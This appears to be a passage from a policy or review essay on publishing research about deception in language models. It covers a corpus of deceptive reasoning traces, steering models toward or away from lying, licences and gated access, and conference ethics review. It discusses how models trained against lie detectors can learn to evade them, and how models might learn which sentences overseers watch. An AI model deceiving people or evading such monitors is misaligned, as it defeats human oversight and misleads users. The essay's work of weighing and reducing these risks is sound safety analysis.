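The evidence that framing shapes experiments is suggestive. Merrill and Srivastava, who describe their work as suppression, counted deceptive acts only after steering towards honesty. Wang and colleagues, who describe theirs as control, steered towards both honesty and deception. Framing may have guided these choices, or the researchers may have chosen their experiments for other reasons and described them afterwards. Merrill and Srivastava steered only one of their four models, so they may have had limited time for steering.

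If the oversight framing kept the researchers from testing the reversed direction, it had a drawback as well as a benefit, because overseers deciding whether the release is safe don't know how much reversing the direction would raise the deception rate.

Norms are harder to observe, and the limited evidence isn't encouraging. One of the six statements concerns a danger in training, another concerns offensive answers, and a third treats the models themselves as the dual-use technology. If the field had a shared standard for these statements, they would presumably address similar questions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* warns that detection methods could help people train evasive models. Von Klinski and colleagues cite that paper among earlier work on probes, but their ethics statement doesn't address the warning.

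Researchers in this field adopt one another's advice when it solves a problem they have. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suggested reading a model's reasoning to check that it believes the opposite of what it says, and Cooney and colleagues built their 13 lying models around that check. A norm of testing for misuse might spread the same way if the tests also improved detectors, but a sentence that only reassures readers gives later researchers nothing they can use.

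As for reviewers, some conferences require authors to discuss the effects of their work, so these passages have an obvious audience. No study appears to compare how reviewers treat the same paper with and without one. Whether a statement *should* reassure them is easier to analyse. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, a reviewer who reads a statement $S$ should update like this:

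$$\frac{P(\text{careful} \mid S)}{P(\text{careless} \mid S)} = \frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{careless})} \times \frac{P(S \mid \text{careful})}{P(S \mid \text{careless})}$$

Suppose that 90% of careful authors and 80% of careless ones write that their work is for oversight. The last fraction is then about 1.1, so the statement should hardly change the reviewer's mind. If 30% of careful authors and 5% of careless ones would withhold a risky file, withholding it multiplies the odds that the author is careful by six. These figures are invented, but in general a reviewer learns little about an author from a statement that requires no effort or sacrifice, because almost anyone would write it.

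### Two papers with the same contents

Two papers could have identical methods, data and code and still be titled "Detecting the turn to deception in AI reasoning" and "Making AI deception reliable".

A skilled fraudster can do exactly the same things with either paper. The blunter title is easier to find and makes the harmful use obvious, which matters if the fraudster hadn't thought of it. But this difference is small if the gentler paper includes a concession like Merrill and Srivastava's, because readers can learn much the same thing from it. A model that read either paper would also learn the same facts about which sentences overseers watch.

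An overseer looking for monitoring tools would find the detection paper more easily and might never open the one with the blunter title. But the detection paper could be more dangerous for a careless developer, who might infer from its title that it offers a ready-made detector to train a model against. That training risks teaching the model to evade the detector. The blunter title would at least put the developer on guard. Oversight framing can therefore make deliberate misuse a little less likely but accidental misuse more likely.

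The titles also give follow-up researchers different goals. Those building on the detection paper would try to raise the AUROC, and those building on the other would try to raise the deception rate. After several rounds of studies, the two groups could have learned very different things, even though they started with the same files.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) is fairly similar to Merrill and Srivastava's paper. Huan's team searched an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the attention heads it uses when someone tells it to lie. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced its lies to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes. Merrill and Srivastava patched 8 of 1,024 heads in their own 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. Both teams also computed steering directions.

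The papers differ more in how they describe their work than in their methods. Huan and colleagues advertise "fine-grained manipulation of lying tendencies" and openly describe steering models both toward and away from lying. But their stated aim is to make models more honest, so their paper is still far from the blunter one in the thought experiment.

The two teams also measured different things. Huan and colleagues had a model play a salesperson and examined the trade-off between honesty and success at the task. They found that dishonesty can help the model reach its goal. Merrill and Srivastava recorded whether their car seller deceived the buyer, but not whether the lie helped make the sale. A dishonest employer would want to know how much lying helps, and so would an overseer trying to predict when models will lie. For both, this difference in measurement matters more than any difference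 in wording.

### Intended and foreseen harm

Even if framing changes little for readers, it might matter for judging authors under the doctrine of double effect. Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its standard form, an action with both a good and a bad effect is permissible only if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is not wrong in itself.
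2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The usual illustration of the doctrine of double effect compares two bomber pilots. One attacks a weapons factory, knowing the explosion will kill civilians nearby, and the other attacks civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. The same number of people may die, but the doctrine rules out only the second attack for certain, because its civilian deaths are the means to victory.

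Merrill and Srivastava's release meets the first three conditions fairly easily. Publishing a research method isn't wrong in itself, and their framing is evidence that they want oversight, not fraud. Misuse isn't a means to their goal, because a detector would work just as well if no fraudster ever read the paper.

Researchers who deliberately make models lie also seem to meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues intended their model to lie and used the lies to get their results, but lies told in an experiment cheat nobody. The harm that matters would come later, if someone used the method on real victims, and that harm would contribute nothing to the research. So almost any study of deception meets the first three conditions if the researchers mean well, whatever they call it.

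That leaves the fourth condition, which is essentially premise 4 of the dual-use argument, and the authors' intentions can't settle it.

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke examined how the doctrine applies to this kind of research in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use* (2013). It fits awkwardly, because in the bombing cases the pilot's own action kills people, and the pilot is nearly certain that it will. A paper harms someone only if another person decides to misuse it, and its authors may have no idea whether anyone will. They may still share the blame if someone does. People hold a pharmacist partly responsible for selling poison to an obviously murderous customer, even if the pharmacist only wanted the money. That judgement depends on how predictable the crime was and what precautions the pharmacist took.

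In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer added that people who foresee harm to others must also try to reduce it, and must accept some sacrifice to do so. Applied to researchers, this would mean asking what they gave up to make misuse less likely. Limiting who may use a corpus would count toward the requirement because it can put off legitimate users, but declining to release models that never existed would not.

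The doctrine treats the two imaginary papers alike if their writers had the same intentions. If whoever wrote the blunter paper hoped to help fraudsters, publishing it would fail the second condition, although its files would be no more dangerous than the other paper's. The doctrine is therefore much more useful for judging whether researchers acted well than for deciding whether the files should be public, which requires knowing what other people will do with them.

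### Whether stated intentions can matter

The obvious objection to oversight framing is that readers can ignore the authors' intentions. The framing can even do harm if it leads reviewers to assume the risk has been handled, so that nobody checks whether the method can also be used to cause deception.

Defenders of framing can reply that it acts on the authors before it reaches any reader, by changing what they build and release. Eshuijs and colleagues provide a good example. Other researchers had mostly used steering to change what a model tells its users. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that steering is better suited to evaluation, because a method that changes a model's answers has to work on every input. In their system, the steered answer never reaches a user. It serves only as a comparison for the judge, and if the steering fails, the original answer is still there to assess. With this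 comparison, one judge's average AUROC for spotting manipulation rose from 0.893 to 0.946. (It made the weakest judge worse at this task, with a fall from 0.813 to 0.730 on a slightly different average.)

In this case, the tool's purpose affected its design, as anyone can check by looking at the system. The dual-use problem remains because the direction can still be reversed. But the tool is an auditing procedure, and a fraudster would have to take it apart to get anything useful.

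The reply is weaker when the framing appears only in the description of a finished release. Merrill and Srivastava's documentation might steer an undecided researcher towards auditing, but it is hard to see what in the corpus itself would differ if they had called it a resource for studying strategic behaviour.

Asking authors to let the framing guide their experiments could also exclude some of the most useful work for overseers, if oversight means detecting and suppressing deception and never producing it. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie and released them, because developing a lie detector requires examples of lies. They consider it an important next step to train models directly against detectors, which is also what someone who wanted an undetectable liar would do. Judged by wording alone, that experiment looks more dangerous than anything Merrill and Srivastava did, but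 without it an overseer can't know whether a detector will still work on a model that has learned to evade it.

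## Licences, restricted access and withheld material

Authors give up almost nothing by saying that a tool is for oversight. Other safeguards have a greater downside because they keep files, permissions or evidence from people who might have put them to good use. Authors can license data for safety research only, share it on request, or keep trained models to themselves. They can also try to keep a publication out of future models' training data.

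### What the localisation corpus promises

In their main text, Merrill and Srivastava promise terms that restrict the corpus to safety and interpretability research. Their appendix on licences mentions "explicit license and usage terms" for the data and code, but it doesn't name the licence, quote the terms or describe any step at which a user has to ask for access. The download address in the paper leads to an account on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. The account's name marks it as an anonymous submission to a 2026 conference. Anonymity is normal during peer review, but a licence needs someone who can answer questions about the terms and object when people break them.

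The promised limit depends on a user's purpose, which is hard to see from outside. A fraudster who trained a model on the deceptive traces would break the terms, but a safety research team could use the same files and computation to make a lying model for testing detectors. Cooney and colleagues did similar work with their 13 lying models.

Limiting use to research may also exclude some overseers. A company that runs a commitment detector on its own sales assistant is overseeing a model but not doing research, so a strict reading of the terms would bar it from using the detector.

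The most awkward case is the careless developer, who trains a model against a commitment detector hoping to make it honest. This is safety research on any ordinary reading, and the appendix lists mitigation research among the intended uses. The developer could follow the licence and the documentation and still produce a model that lies in ways the detector misses, as happened with some of Cundy and Gleave's models. Documentation could help more than a licence here, because it can warn people about this particular experiment and set out the conditions under which it is safer.

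Cundy and Gleave released their dataset, DolusChat, much more openly. A footnote in their paper gives download addresses for the data and code and sets no conditions. They also published the full prompt they used to generate the examples with three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so someone could produce a similar dataset even if the original disappeared.

DolusChat weakens the case for restricting the localisation corpus, because anyone can already download its tens of thousands of paired honest and deceptive answers and train on them. Restricting the corpus can prevent only the additional harm that its reasoning traces and sentence-level labels make possible, and the extent of that harm is unknown.

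### Whether licence terms survive reuse

Licences that forbid particular uses are fairly common in AI. Developers often call them Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) counted them on 24.0% of the 174,163 licensed models on Hugging Face in January 2024. By May 2025 the share was 12.1% of almost 650,000, according to McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*. The number of such models therefore roughly doubled, from about 42,000 to 79,000, while their share halved. (The two counts may not group licences in quite the same way.)

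McDuff and colleagues also ran a website that generates these licences. People made 308 of them in 14 months, and they chose the research-only version most often. A ban on deliberately deceiving or misleading people was among the most popular clauses. A fraudster who uses a model to cheat customers may therefore already be breaking its licence as well as the law, and another licence on a dataset is unlikely to deter them.

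Some developers have dropped their restrictions. Dolma, a large collection of training text, first had a licence with use restrictions and later switched to an open one. The switch allowed the developers of OLMo, a family of models trained on Dolma, to release their models under a permissive licence. Restrictions on the localisation corpus could make it similarly hard for a university group to freely share a detector trained on it.

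In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what happens to licence terms as people reuse models and data. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models in April 2025, then searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for programs that mention any of about 9,000 of the more popular models. They kept only programs that run a model, which left 136,375 projects. They then checked whether each model's licence was compatible with the licences of its datasets, and whether each project's licence was compatible with the licences of the models it uses.

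| Measure | Dataset to model | Model to project |
|---|---|---|
| Links with a licence conflict | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| Non-commercial licences that survived | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Machine-learning licences, often with use restrictions, that survived | Not reported | 0.4% |

The 35.5% rate depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under the rules of an earlier study the rate is 1.1%, and under the European Union's it is 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues added rules for machine-learning licences, many of which require a program to pass on the model's original terms. A switch from one of these licences to a permissive one accounts for 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts. Without those conflicts, the rate would be about 5%.

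It is debatable how many of those switches break a licence. A program that downloads a model from Hugging Face each time it runs doesn't distribute the model, and its developers may mean their permissive licence to cover only their own code. The study didn't examine what people used the models for, so it is better evidence that restrictions stop being passed on than that people violate them.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar drift within families of models on Hugging Face. When people publish an adapted model under a different licence from the original, they tend to move from commercial and restrictive licences towards permissive ones or ones that require open sharing.

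Jewitt and colleagues attribute the drift to convenience, limited knowledge of licences and perhaps platform defaults. Their software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects, which also suggests carelessness more than defiance. This is a problem for use-restricted datasets, because a licence mainly influences people who would obey it if they saw it. A conscientious developer who finds a copy without its terms won't know that any restriction exists. The missing licence wouldn't look suspicious either, since 72% of datasets on Hugging Face had none, according to *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024).

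### Who enforces the terms

McDuff and colleagues say that tools for tracking whether people obey these licences are "severely lacking". Software can scan a program for restricted code, but it can't easily detect whether someone is using that code for a forbidden purpose. Large companies may be able to watch for misuse, but university groups usually can't. McDuff and colleagues suggest public channels for reporting violations, and hidden marks that would let developers trace a model or its output. They also note that courts haven't tested the clauses.

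Hugging Face has enforced a licence in at least one dispute. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) recounts that the company removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, including one called "XiJinPing Singing". Its staff publicly explained one removal by citing a section of the underlying project's licence. Enforcement was relatively easy because the model was on a public page and its name identified its subject. A platform cannot remove a deceptive sales assistant that someone trains and keeps on a private computer.

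Licences may offer less legal protection than they appear to. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that copyright largely doesn't cover model weights or the text that models produce, so there may be little to license. The traces in the localisation corpus are model-produced text. A contract could still bind someone who agreed to it, but probably not a third party who got the files from that person.

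### Access on request

An access gate replaces anonymous downloads with an agreement between the data provider and a named person. Stanford University set one up in August 2026 for a small dataset called DelusionEval. The parties to its *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026) are the university's trustees, the person requesting the data and, where there is one, that person's institution. Before requesting access, applicants must read the agreement, supply information about themselves and confirm that they will comply.

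Restricting access to the localisation corpus in this way would have several advantages over a licence alone. The owner could ask applicants what they planned to train and catch careless developers before they ran the experiment. Institutions have reputations to lose and can discipline their staff. A malicious developer would have to lie on the application form or get a copy from someone else.

Finding a copy becomes easier as the number of users grows. If each of $n$ approved users independently has a probability $q$ of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is

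$$P(\text{leak}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each user independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file (an invented value for $q$), the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 users and 87% with 200. Restricted access therefore protects a file best when few people have it, but detectors improve when many people test them. An owner who wants both protection and wide testing has to choose applicants carefully, which takes time that small research groups may not have.

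The database's size offers little extra protection. Most of its roughly 2.2 terabytes is sampled continuations. Going by the average trace lengths that Merrill and Srivastava report, the 100,000 traces contain about 73 million words, or less than half a gigabyte of plain text. A user could send the traces to someone else in minutes, and they are the part a misuser would most want for training.

### Withholding trained models

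Withholding a trained model means that anyone else who wants one has to train it. How much protection this gives depends on the cost of the training and on whether the materials needed for it are public. Training a large language model to deceive well could take considerable work.

A commitment detector is much easier to rebuild. Merrill and Srivastava's classifiers use XGBoost, a standard program that combines many small decision trees and trains quickly on an ordinary computer. Someone with the corpus would still have to run one of the four language models over the traces to collect activations and attention patterns, but this takes far less computation than sampling fifty continuations at each point. Keeping a detector private while releasing the corpus and the code would therefore delay a capable misuser by days or weeks.

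A detector that a company trained on its own private data would be better protected, because a misuser who practised against a copy couldn't be sure that the same lies would get past the original.

### Keeping the method out of training data

Safeguards against human misuse do little to stop a model from learning how overseers look for deception. Developers train language models on text that automatic programs called crawlers collect from the web. Authors can keep files away from crawlers by putting them behind a login or in an encrypted archive. They can also add a unique string of characters to every file so that developers can find and remove those files before training.

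The second measure works only if developers cooperate and people who copy the files leave the string in place. Merrill and Srivastava mention neither measure in their appendix on safeguards.

Keeping the corpus out of training data is much more practical than keeping the idea out. A model could learn which kind of sentence overseers look for from one line in a news article, and the article wouldn't carry the string that marks material for exclusion. Many models can also search the web while they work, so removing a paper from the training data doesn't stop a model from reading it later.

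There are still good reasons to exclude the data. The corpus contains 50,000 reasoning traces that end in deception, and a model accidentally trained on them might imitate them. Tests on the five settings would also be harder to interpret if the model had already seen the traces, because it might be repeating what it had read.

### What readers lose when evidence is missing

Merrill and Srivastava publish their evidence and try to limit how people use it. A company can instead show its evidence to a trusted outsider and publish only the conclusions. The clearest recent example comes from research on the pace of AI progress, not deception.

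In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

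A company might keep research shortcuts from its rivals for safety reasons, because it worries about a dangerous race, or for commercial ones, because it wants to stay ahead. Readers can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction without seeing the redacted material.

Outside readers also could not weigh the redacted evidence for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The two ends of that range would call for very different responses. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. If the evidence had been public, other researchers could have tried to narrow the range or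 argued for a different one.

METR reduced this loss by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

Independent access still gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read was less definite. It gave a central estimate only just below twofold and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed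 that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Companies can give evaluators access without redacting this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier pilot, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. But the pilot dealt with the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control, and evidence about that risk may be less useful to competitors.

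A similar arrangement could work for a strong deception detector. An outside evaluator could train models against it, publish how often they evaded it, and keep the detector private. But readers would depend on the evaluator to catch mistakes. The threshold error in the 2025 probe was found because another team could repeat the work.

### Which safeguards stop whom

The table assumes that the paper describing the method stays public.

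| Safeguard | Malicious developer | Careless developer | Model that has read the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for safety research only | Doesn't stop them, though it may give a platform grounds to remove public copies | Stops some commercial uses, if the terms are still attached, but not well-meant research | No effect |
| Access on request | Delays them until someone leaks a copy | Can stop them, if the owner asks about planned training | Keeps the files from crawlers, but not the paper |
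| Documentation of intended uses | No effect | Can stop them, if it warns against training on the detector | No effect |
| Synthetic data | No effect, since it protects privacy | No effect | No effect |
| Withholding a trained detector | Delays them briefly if the corpus and code are public, and longer if they aren't | Removes a ready-made detector to train against | Little effect, since a description is enough |
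| Exclusion from training data | No effect | No effect | Helps only if developers cooperate and the model can't look the method up |

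## How reviewers and research communities judge these arguments

Authors choose their licences and which files to withhold, and peer reviewers are usually the first outsiders who can press them to choose differently. Research on deception in language models often appears at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and at the ACL conferences on language technology. All of them expect authors to consider misuse, but they differ in how much authors must write about it and in what a dissatisfied reviewer can do.

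### What authors have to disclose

In 2020, NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements and a separate ethics review. A year later it moved to a checklist on responsible research, which NeurIPS (2021) described as a way to cover more issues and get authors thinking about them while they write.

The present rules are looser about form. The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) doesn't require a section on broader impacts, but authors should still consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. Under the deception clause in the handbook's code of ethics, researchers should say whether their approach could help someone deceive people in harmful ways, such as fraud. That clause plainly covers a chatbot that conceals a car's faults, but less clearly covers a model that learns to evade its overseers, since this might happen without anyone being cheated.

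NeurIPS also asks authors to license data with a clear statement of its intended use, and to control access to models with a high risk of misuse. In the same code of ethics, it asks them to release the source code, settings and other details that outsiders need to check a result. Both requests are reasonable, but the code of ethics doesn't rank them, so authors with a file that could be misused have to decide which matters more.

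NeurIPS rejects any submission without the checklist before review. Two of its questions concern dual use. Authors should use the "broader impacts" question to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application. Someone who improves image generators might mention deepfakes, for example, but someone who invents a general way to train neural networks needn't. Counterfactual localisation falls somewhere between these examples, because restarting a trace from the middle is a general technique, but a corpus of deceptive traces has a fairly direct path to misuse.

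The other question is about safeguards, and its guidance deals mainly with models. The only datasets it mentions are those scraped from the internet, which might contain unsafe images. Merrill and Srivastava's corpus wasn't scraped, so they could plausibly have answered "not applicable", even though someone could use the data to train a lying model. Answering "no" or "not applicable" isn't generally grounds for rejection anyway.

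Page limits may also affect how much authors write about misuse. ICML sets no length limit on impact statements and doesn't count them toward the main paper's eight pages. At NeurIPS, any discussion of misuse in the main text has to fit within nine pages along with the results. Merrill and Srivastava gave it two sentences there and put the rest in an appendix, which NeurIPS doesn't require reviewers to read.

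Extra space for an impact statement doesn't guarantee that authors will think more about risks. ICML's 2024 template included a stock sentence for papers whose consequences authors felt no need to highlight. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, has a full statement that names the risk of evasion, and this evidently didn't prevent its acceptance.

ICLR requires authors to accept a code of ethics and encourages, but doesn't require, an ethics statement of up to a page. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the ACL conferences, expects a completed checklist and a discussion of possible effects on society. Its organisers based their checklist largely on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021, but they also ask authors to consider dual use.

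### Who can stop a paper

Merrill and Srivastava appear to have submitted their work to the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, judging by the name of the account that holds the localisation corpus. Under the *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers should send a paper to ethics review only if it appears to raise an issue under the code of ethics and they are unsure how serious the issue is or what the authors should do about it. A reviewer who understands the problem should instead describe it and suggest a remedy.

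In one example, a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails seems to lack suitable access controls. A reviewer who doesn't know what is normal in that field should ask for help.

This is a sensible way to use volunteers, who review up to five papers each. But it depends on ordinary reviewers recognising the limits of their knowledge. A reviewer who knows a lot about attention heads but little about fraud might feel sure that a corpus of card games and job negotiations is harmless. Under the two conditions, the paper would then not reach the people who might disagree.

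Ethics reviewers then examine the concern. In 2024, NeurIPS told them to judge whether a claimed risk was real and whether the authors had done enough to reduce it. They can recommend changes but can't reject a paper. The program chairs, who run the selection, can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science is. *Call for Ethics Reviewers* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes such rejections as rare and reserved for gross violations. Authors in past cases received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

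ICML lets ordinary reviewers act on ethical concerns more directly, through the grades they give. Its *Reviewer Instructions* (ICML, 2026) reserve the top two of six grades for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations". They list incompletely addressed ethical considerations among the reasons for a "reject", and unaddressed ones among the reasons for a "strong reject". Reviewers can also flag a paper for harmful applications or for problems with privacy, law or research practice.

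A reviewer at either conference can ask for a named licence, a discussion of evasion or tighter access, and can lower the score if the authors refuse. It's much less clear what counts as an adequate answer. For papers on applications tied to human rights, such as weapons, ICML in 2025 expected a thoughtful discussion of the risks but didn't require suggestions for reducing them. Both conferences also tell reviewers to reward openness about harms. That rule is good for encouraging honesty, but it lets authors satisfy a reviewer mostly by writing about risks, without testing or withholding anything.

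### Review after the method is public

NeurIPS lets authors post a paper online before or during review. Merrill and Srivastava's paper was public in May 2026. Their dataset's address points to a track in which the main review period began on 29 May, the main ethics review ran from 6 to 20 July, and decisions were due on 24 September. By the time an ethics reviewer could have raised a concern, the method would have been public for more than a month.

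Rejecting a paper at that stage withholds the conference's endorsement, but the paper stays public. Reviewers can still influence unreleased material, such as a trained detector, and ask for better terms and documentation for a public corpus.

The track's rules also make one of the more useful safeguards harder to adopt. Reviewers must be able to get a dataset without making a personal request to the lead researcher. NeurIPS permits restricted access only in rare cases, where there is an ethical or public-interest reason and an established, efficient process for approving users. A standing application form like Stanford's for DelusionEval might qualify. An arrangement in which applicants email the authors and explain what they plan to train probably wouldn't. (The rule exists for a good reason, since reviewers can't assess data they can't open, and a personal request could reveal who they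 are.)

The track is stricter about documentation. Every new dataset needs a machine-readable description, and authors should record its intended uses, limitations, known biases and likely effects on society. Software checks whether these fields are present, and placeholder text can lead to rejection. But a completed field is only evidence that the authors have named an intended use, and the track leaves reviewers to judge whether they have considered unintended uses.

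### How well disclosure and ethics review work

The 2020 NeurIPS requirement gave researchers many statements to study. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed a sample of 300 in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other things, but differed widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the 2020 NeurIPS papers for *AI Ethics Statements*. They compared how willing authors in different places, institutions and subjects were to discuss harms alongside benefits, and concluded that a requirement like this needs better incentives and clearer guidance.

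In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) read 231 impact statements and every publicly available ethics review to see whom authors hold responsible for preventing harm and whether authors think they can do anything about it. Oversight framing raises the same issue, because a licence that limits a corpus to safety research leaves most of the work of preventing misuse to the people who download it.

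All three studies analyse what people wrote. None tested whether writing a statement led authors to release anything differently or prevented misuse, so they don't show whether disclosure reduces harm. They also predate the current rules by several years.

In 2021, reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 papers submitted to NeurIPS, or about 3%, for ethics review, according to the organisers' retrospective. The low rate could mean that few papers raise serious concerns, or that reviewers miss many that do. Finding out which would require a second group of reviewers, with more training in ethics, to check a random sample of the unflagged papers.

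Outsiders can't easily tell from the public record how reviewers judge these arguments. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label papers flagged for ethics review, and when one is accepted, its authors decide whether to release the reviews. This protects people from suspicion over unfounded concerns, but the public reviews are probably not typical, since authors have more reason to release favourable ones.

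Concern about dual use doesn't reliably lead researchers to act. Most of the language-technology researchers and practitioners whom Kaffee and colleagues surveyed in 2023 worried that someone might misuse their work, but they took only limited steps to prevent it. The survey had 48 complete responses, all from people who chose to take part, so it can't establish how common this is across the field. People who care about dual use were presumably more likely to respond, which would make the lack of action more striking. Kaffee and colleagues proposed adding questions on dual use to existing conference checklists. This would take little effort and might help authors who have never considered the problem, but it would do less for those who are already aware of it and don't know what to do next.

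### The life-science alternative

Biologists have a procedure that starts much earlier. Under a May 2024 White House policy, scientists with federal funding must check proposed work against a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins and a list of worrying outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or escape standard tests. If a project matches, a committee at the scientist's institution reviews it and draws up a plan to reduce the risk, which the funding agency must approve. If the work could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous, the government department that would fund it also reviews it.

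This system is unsettled. In May 2025, a presidential order required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger harmful abilities, and required officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy. AI researchers who want to copy biology's system would therefore be copying a design that the government judged inadequate after a year.

Still, early review raises questions while they are easy to answer. The localisation project took weeks of computing that somebody had to plan, so a committee could have asked at the start who would be able to download the corpus, under which licence, and whether anyone would test steering towards deception. Early review also makes an institution responsible for the dataset, and the institution can keep answering questions about it after the students who built it have moved on.

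The main difficulty is enforcement. A biologist usually needs a suitable laboratory and very often public money, so a funder can stop a project by refusing to pay for it. Studying deception in a small language model takes only a free download and rented processors, so companies and hobbyists could ignore a rule that binds university groups.

The list is also hard to write. The obvious counterpart to the rule about pathogens that escape standard tests would be a rule about experiments that make deception harder to detect. But that rule would cover Cundy and Gleave's experiments, which overseers need, and mostly miss the localisation corpus, whose creators tested no evasion. A slow approval process would delay some of the most useful defensive research, and the harm it might prevent is far smaller than a pandemic.

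Starace and colleagues' four risk levels would reduce this problem by matching precautions to what a project could enable. But someone would still have to assign the levels, and reviewers with no shared experience of such cases would probably disagree a good deal.

Copying biology's full system for reviewing dual-use research looks excessive for work like counterfactual localisation. The case is stronger for a short review, before work starts, of projects that plan to train evasive models and release them. Few projects would need this review, reviewers could focus on whether to release the models, and researchers could still publish their findings in full.

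### Reviewing the localisation paper

The table lists what a reviewer might ask about *The Point of No Return*. "Without evidence" means that the paper addresses the point but contains nothing readers could use to check it.

| Question | What the authors provide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the selected heads affect deception or only accompany it? | Patching in four models, with four kinds of control | Answered, for one exact sentence at a time |
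| Does the corpus expose personal data? | All the traces come from artificial settings | Answered |
| Did the crowd workers receive fair pay? | $0.15 per example, at about a minute each | Answered |
| Would the work help overseers? | Classifiers tested in unfamiliar settings, and a small steering test | Answered in part |
| What may people do with the corpus? | A promise of restrictive terms, with no licence named | Without evidence |
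| Will the oversight framing limit misuse? | A description of how they present the release | Without evidence |
| Does steering the other way increase deception? | Behavioural tests of steering towards honesty only | Open |
| Could a model learn to evade the classifiers? | No test | Open |
| What would a misuser gain beyond existing data and methods? | No estimate | Open |

The answers about pay and personal data are the easiest to check, partly because NeurIPS has definite rules on them. A worker paid 15 cents a minute earns $9 an hour, which is above the US federal minimum of $7.25 but below the minimum in many states, so a careful reviewer would ask where the workers lived. NeurIPS has no comparable threshold for dual use.

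The evidence on the attention heads is good enough to be worth questioning in detail. In the Bluff card game, swapping in honest activations made the deceptive sentence 45.5% less likely per token in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Swapping in deceptive activations from unrelated traces made it 34.2% less likely, three quarters of that effect. Merrill and Srivastava attribute this second result to the disruption that any replacement causes, so the first figure overstates how much the honest content matters. A reviewer might also ask why the average over unseen settings covers three settings for the smallest Qwen model and four for the others.

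Of the open questions, reversed steering would be the cheapest to settle. With the original test's ten starting points in each of five settings, and 50 continuations from each, a test in the opposite direction would need

$$10 \times 5 \times 50 = 2{,}500 \text{ continuations}$$

compared with about 94 million in the whole project. NeurIPS allows authors to include new results in their replies to reviewers, so they could run this test in the few days they have to respond.

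A reviewer who asks how well the reversed direction works creates a risk, because NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers. If the direction works well, the reply would make that public. An ethics review may be a better place to ask, since authors can keep it private. The risk is small, though, because other researchers have already published results for steering towards deception.

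Testing whether a model can learn to evade the classifiers would take longer, because someone would have to train a model against them. A reviewer could reasonably accept a clear one-sentence warning to developers instead, saying that nobody has shown the classifiers to be safe as a training signal. This would address careless developers, whom the present discussion of misuse doesn't mention.

The authors describe their corpus as, to their knowledge, the largest deception dataset by token count, and present its size as a benefit to researchers. Reviewers should also consider that a larger dataset is more useful to someone who wants to train a model to lie. Estimating how much a misuser would gain would require comparing training on the deceptive traces with training on data that is already public, such as DolusChat. Requiring that experiment for acceptance would be too much, but the authors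 could at least discuss the comparison.

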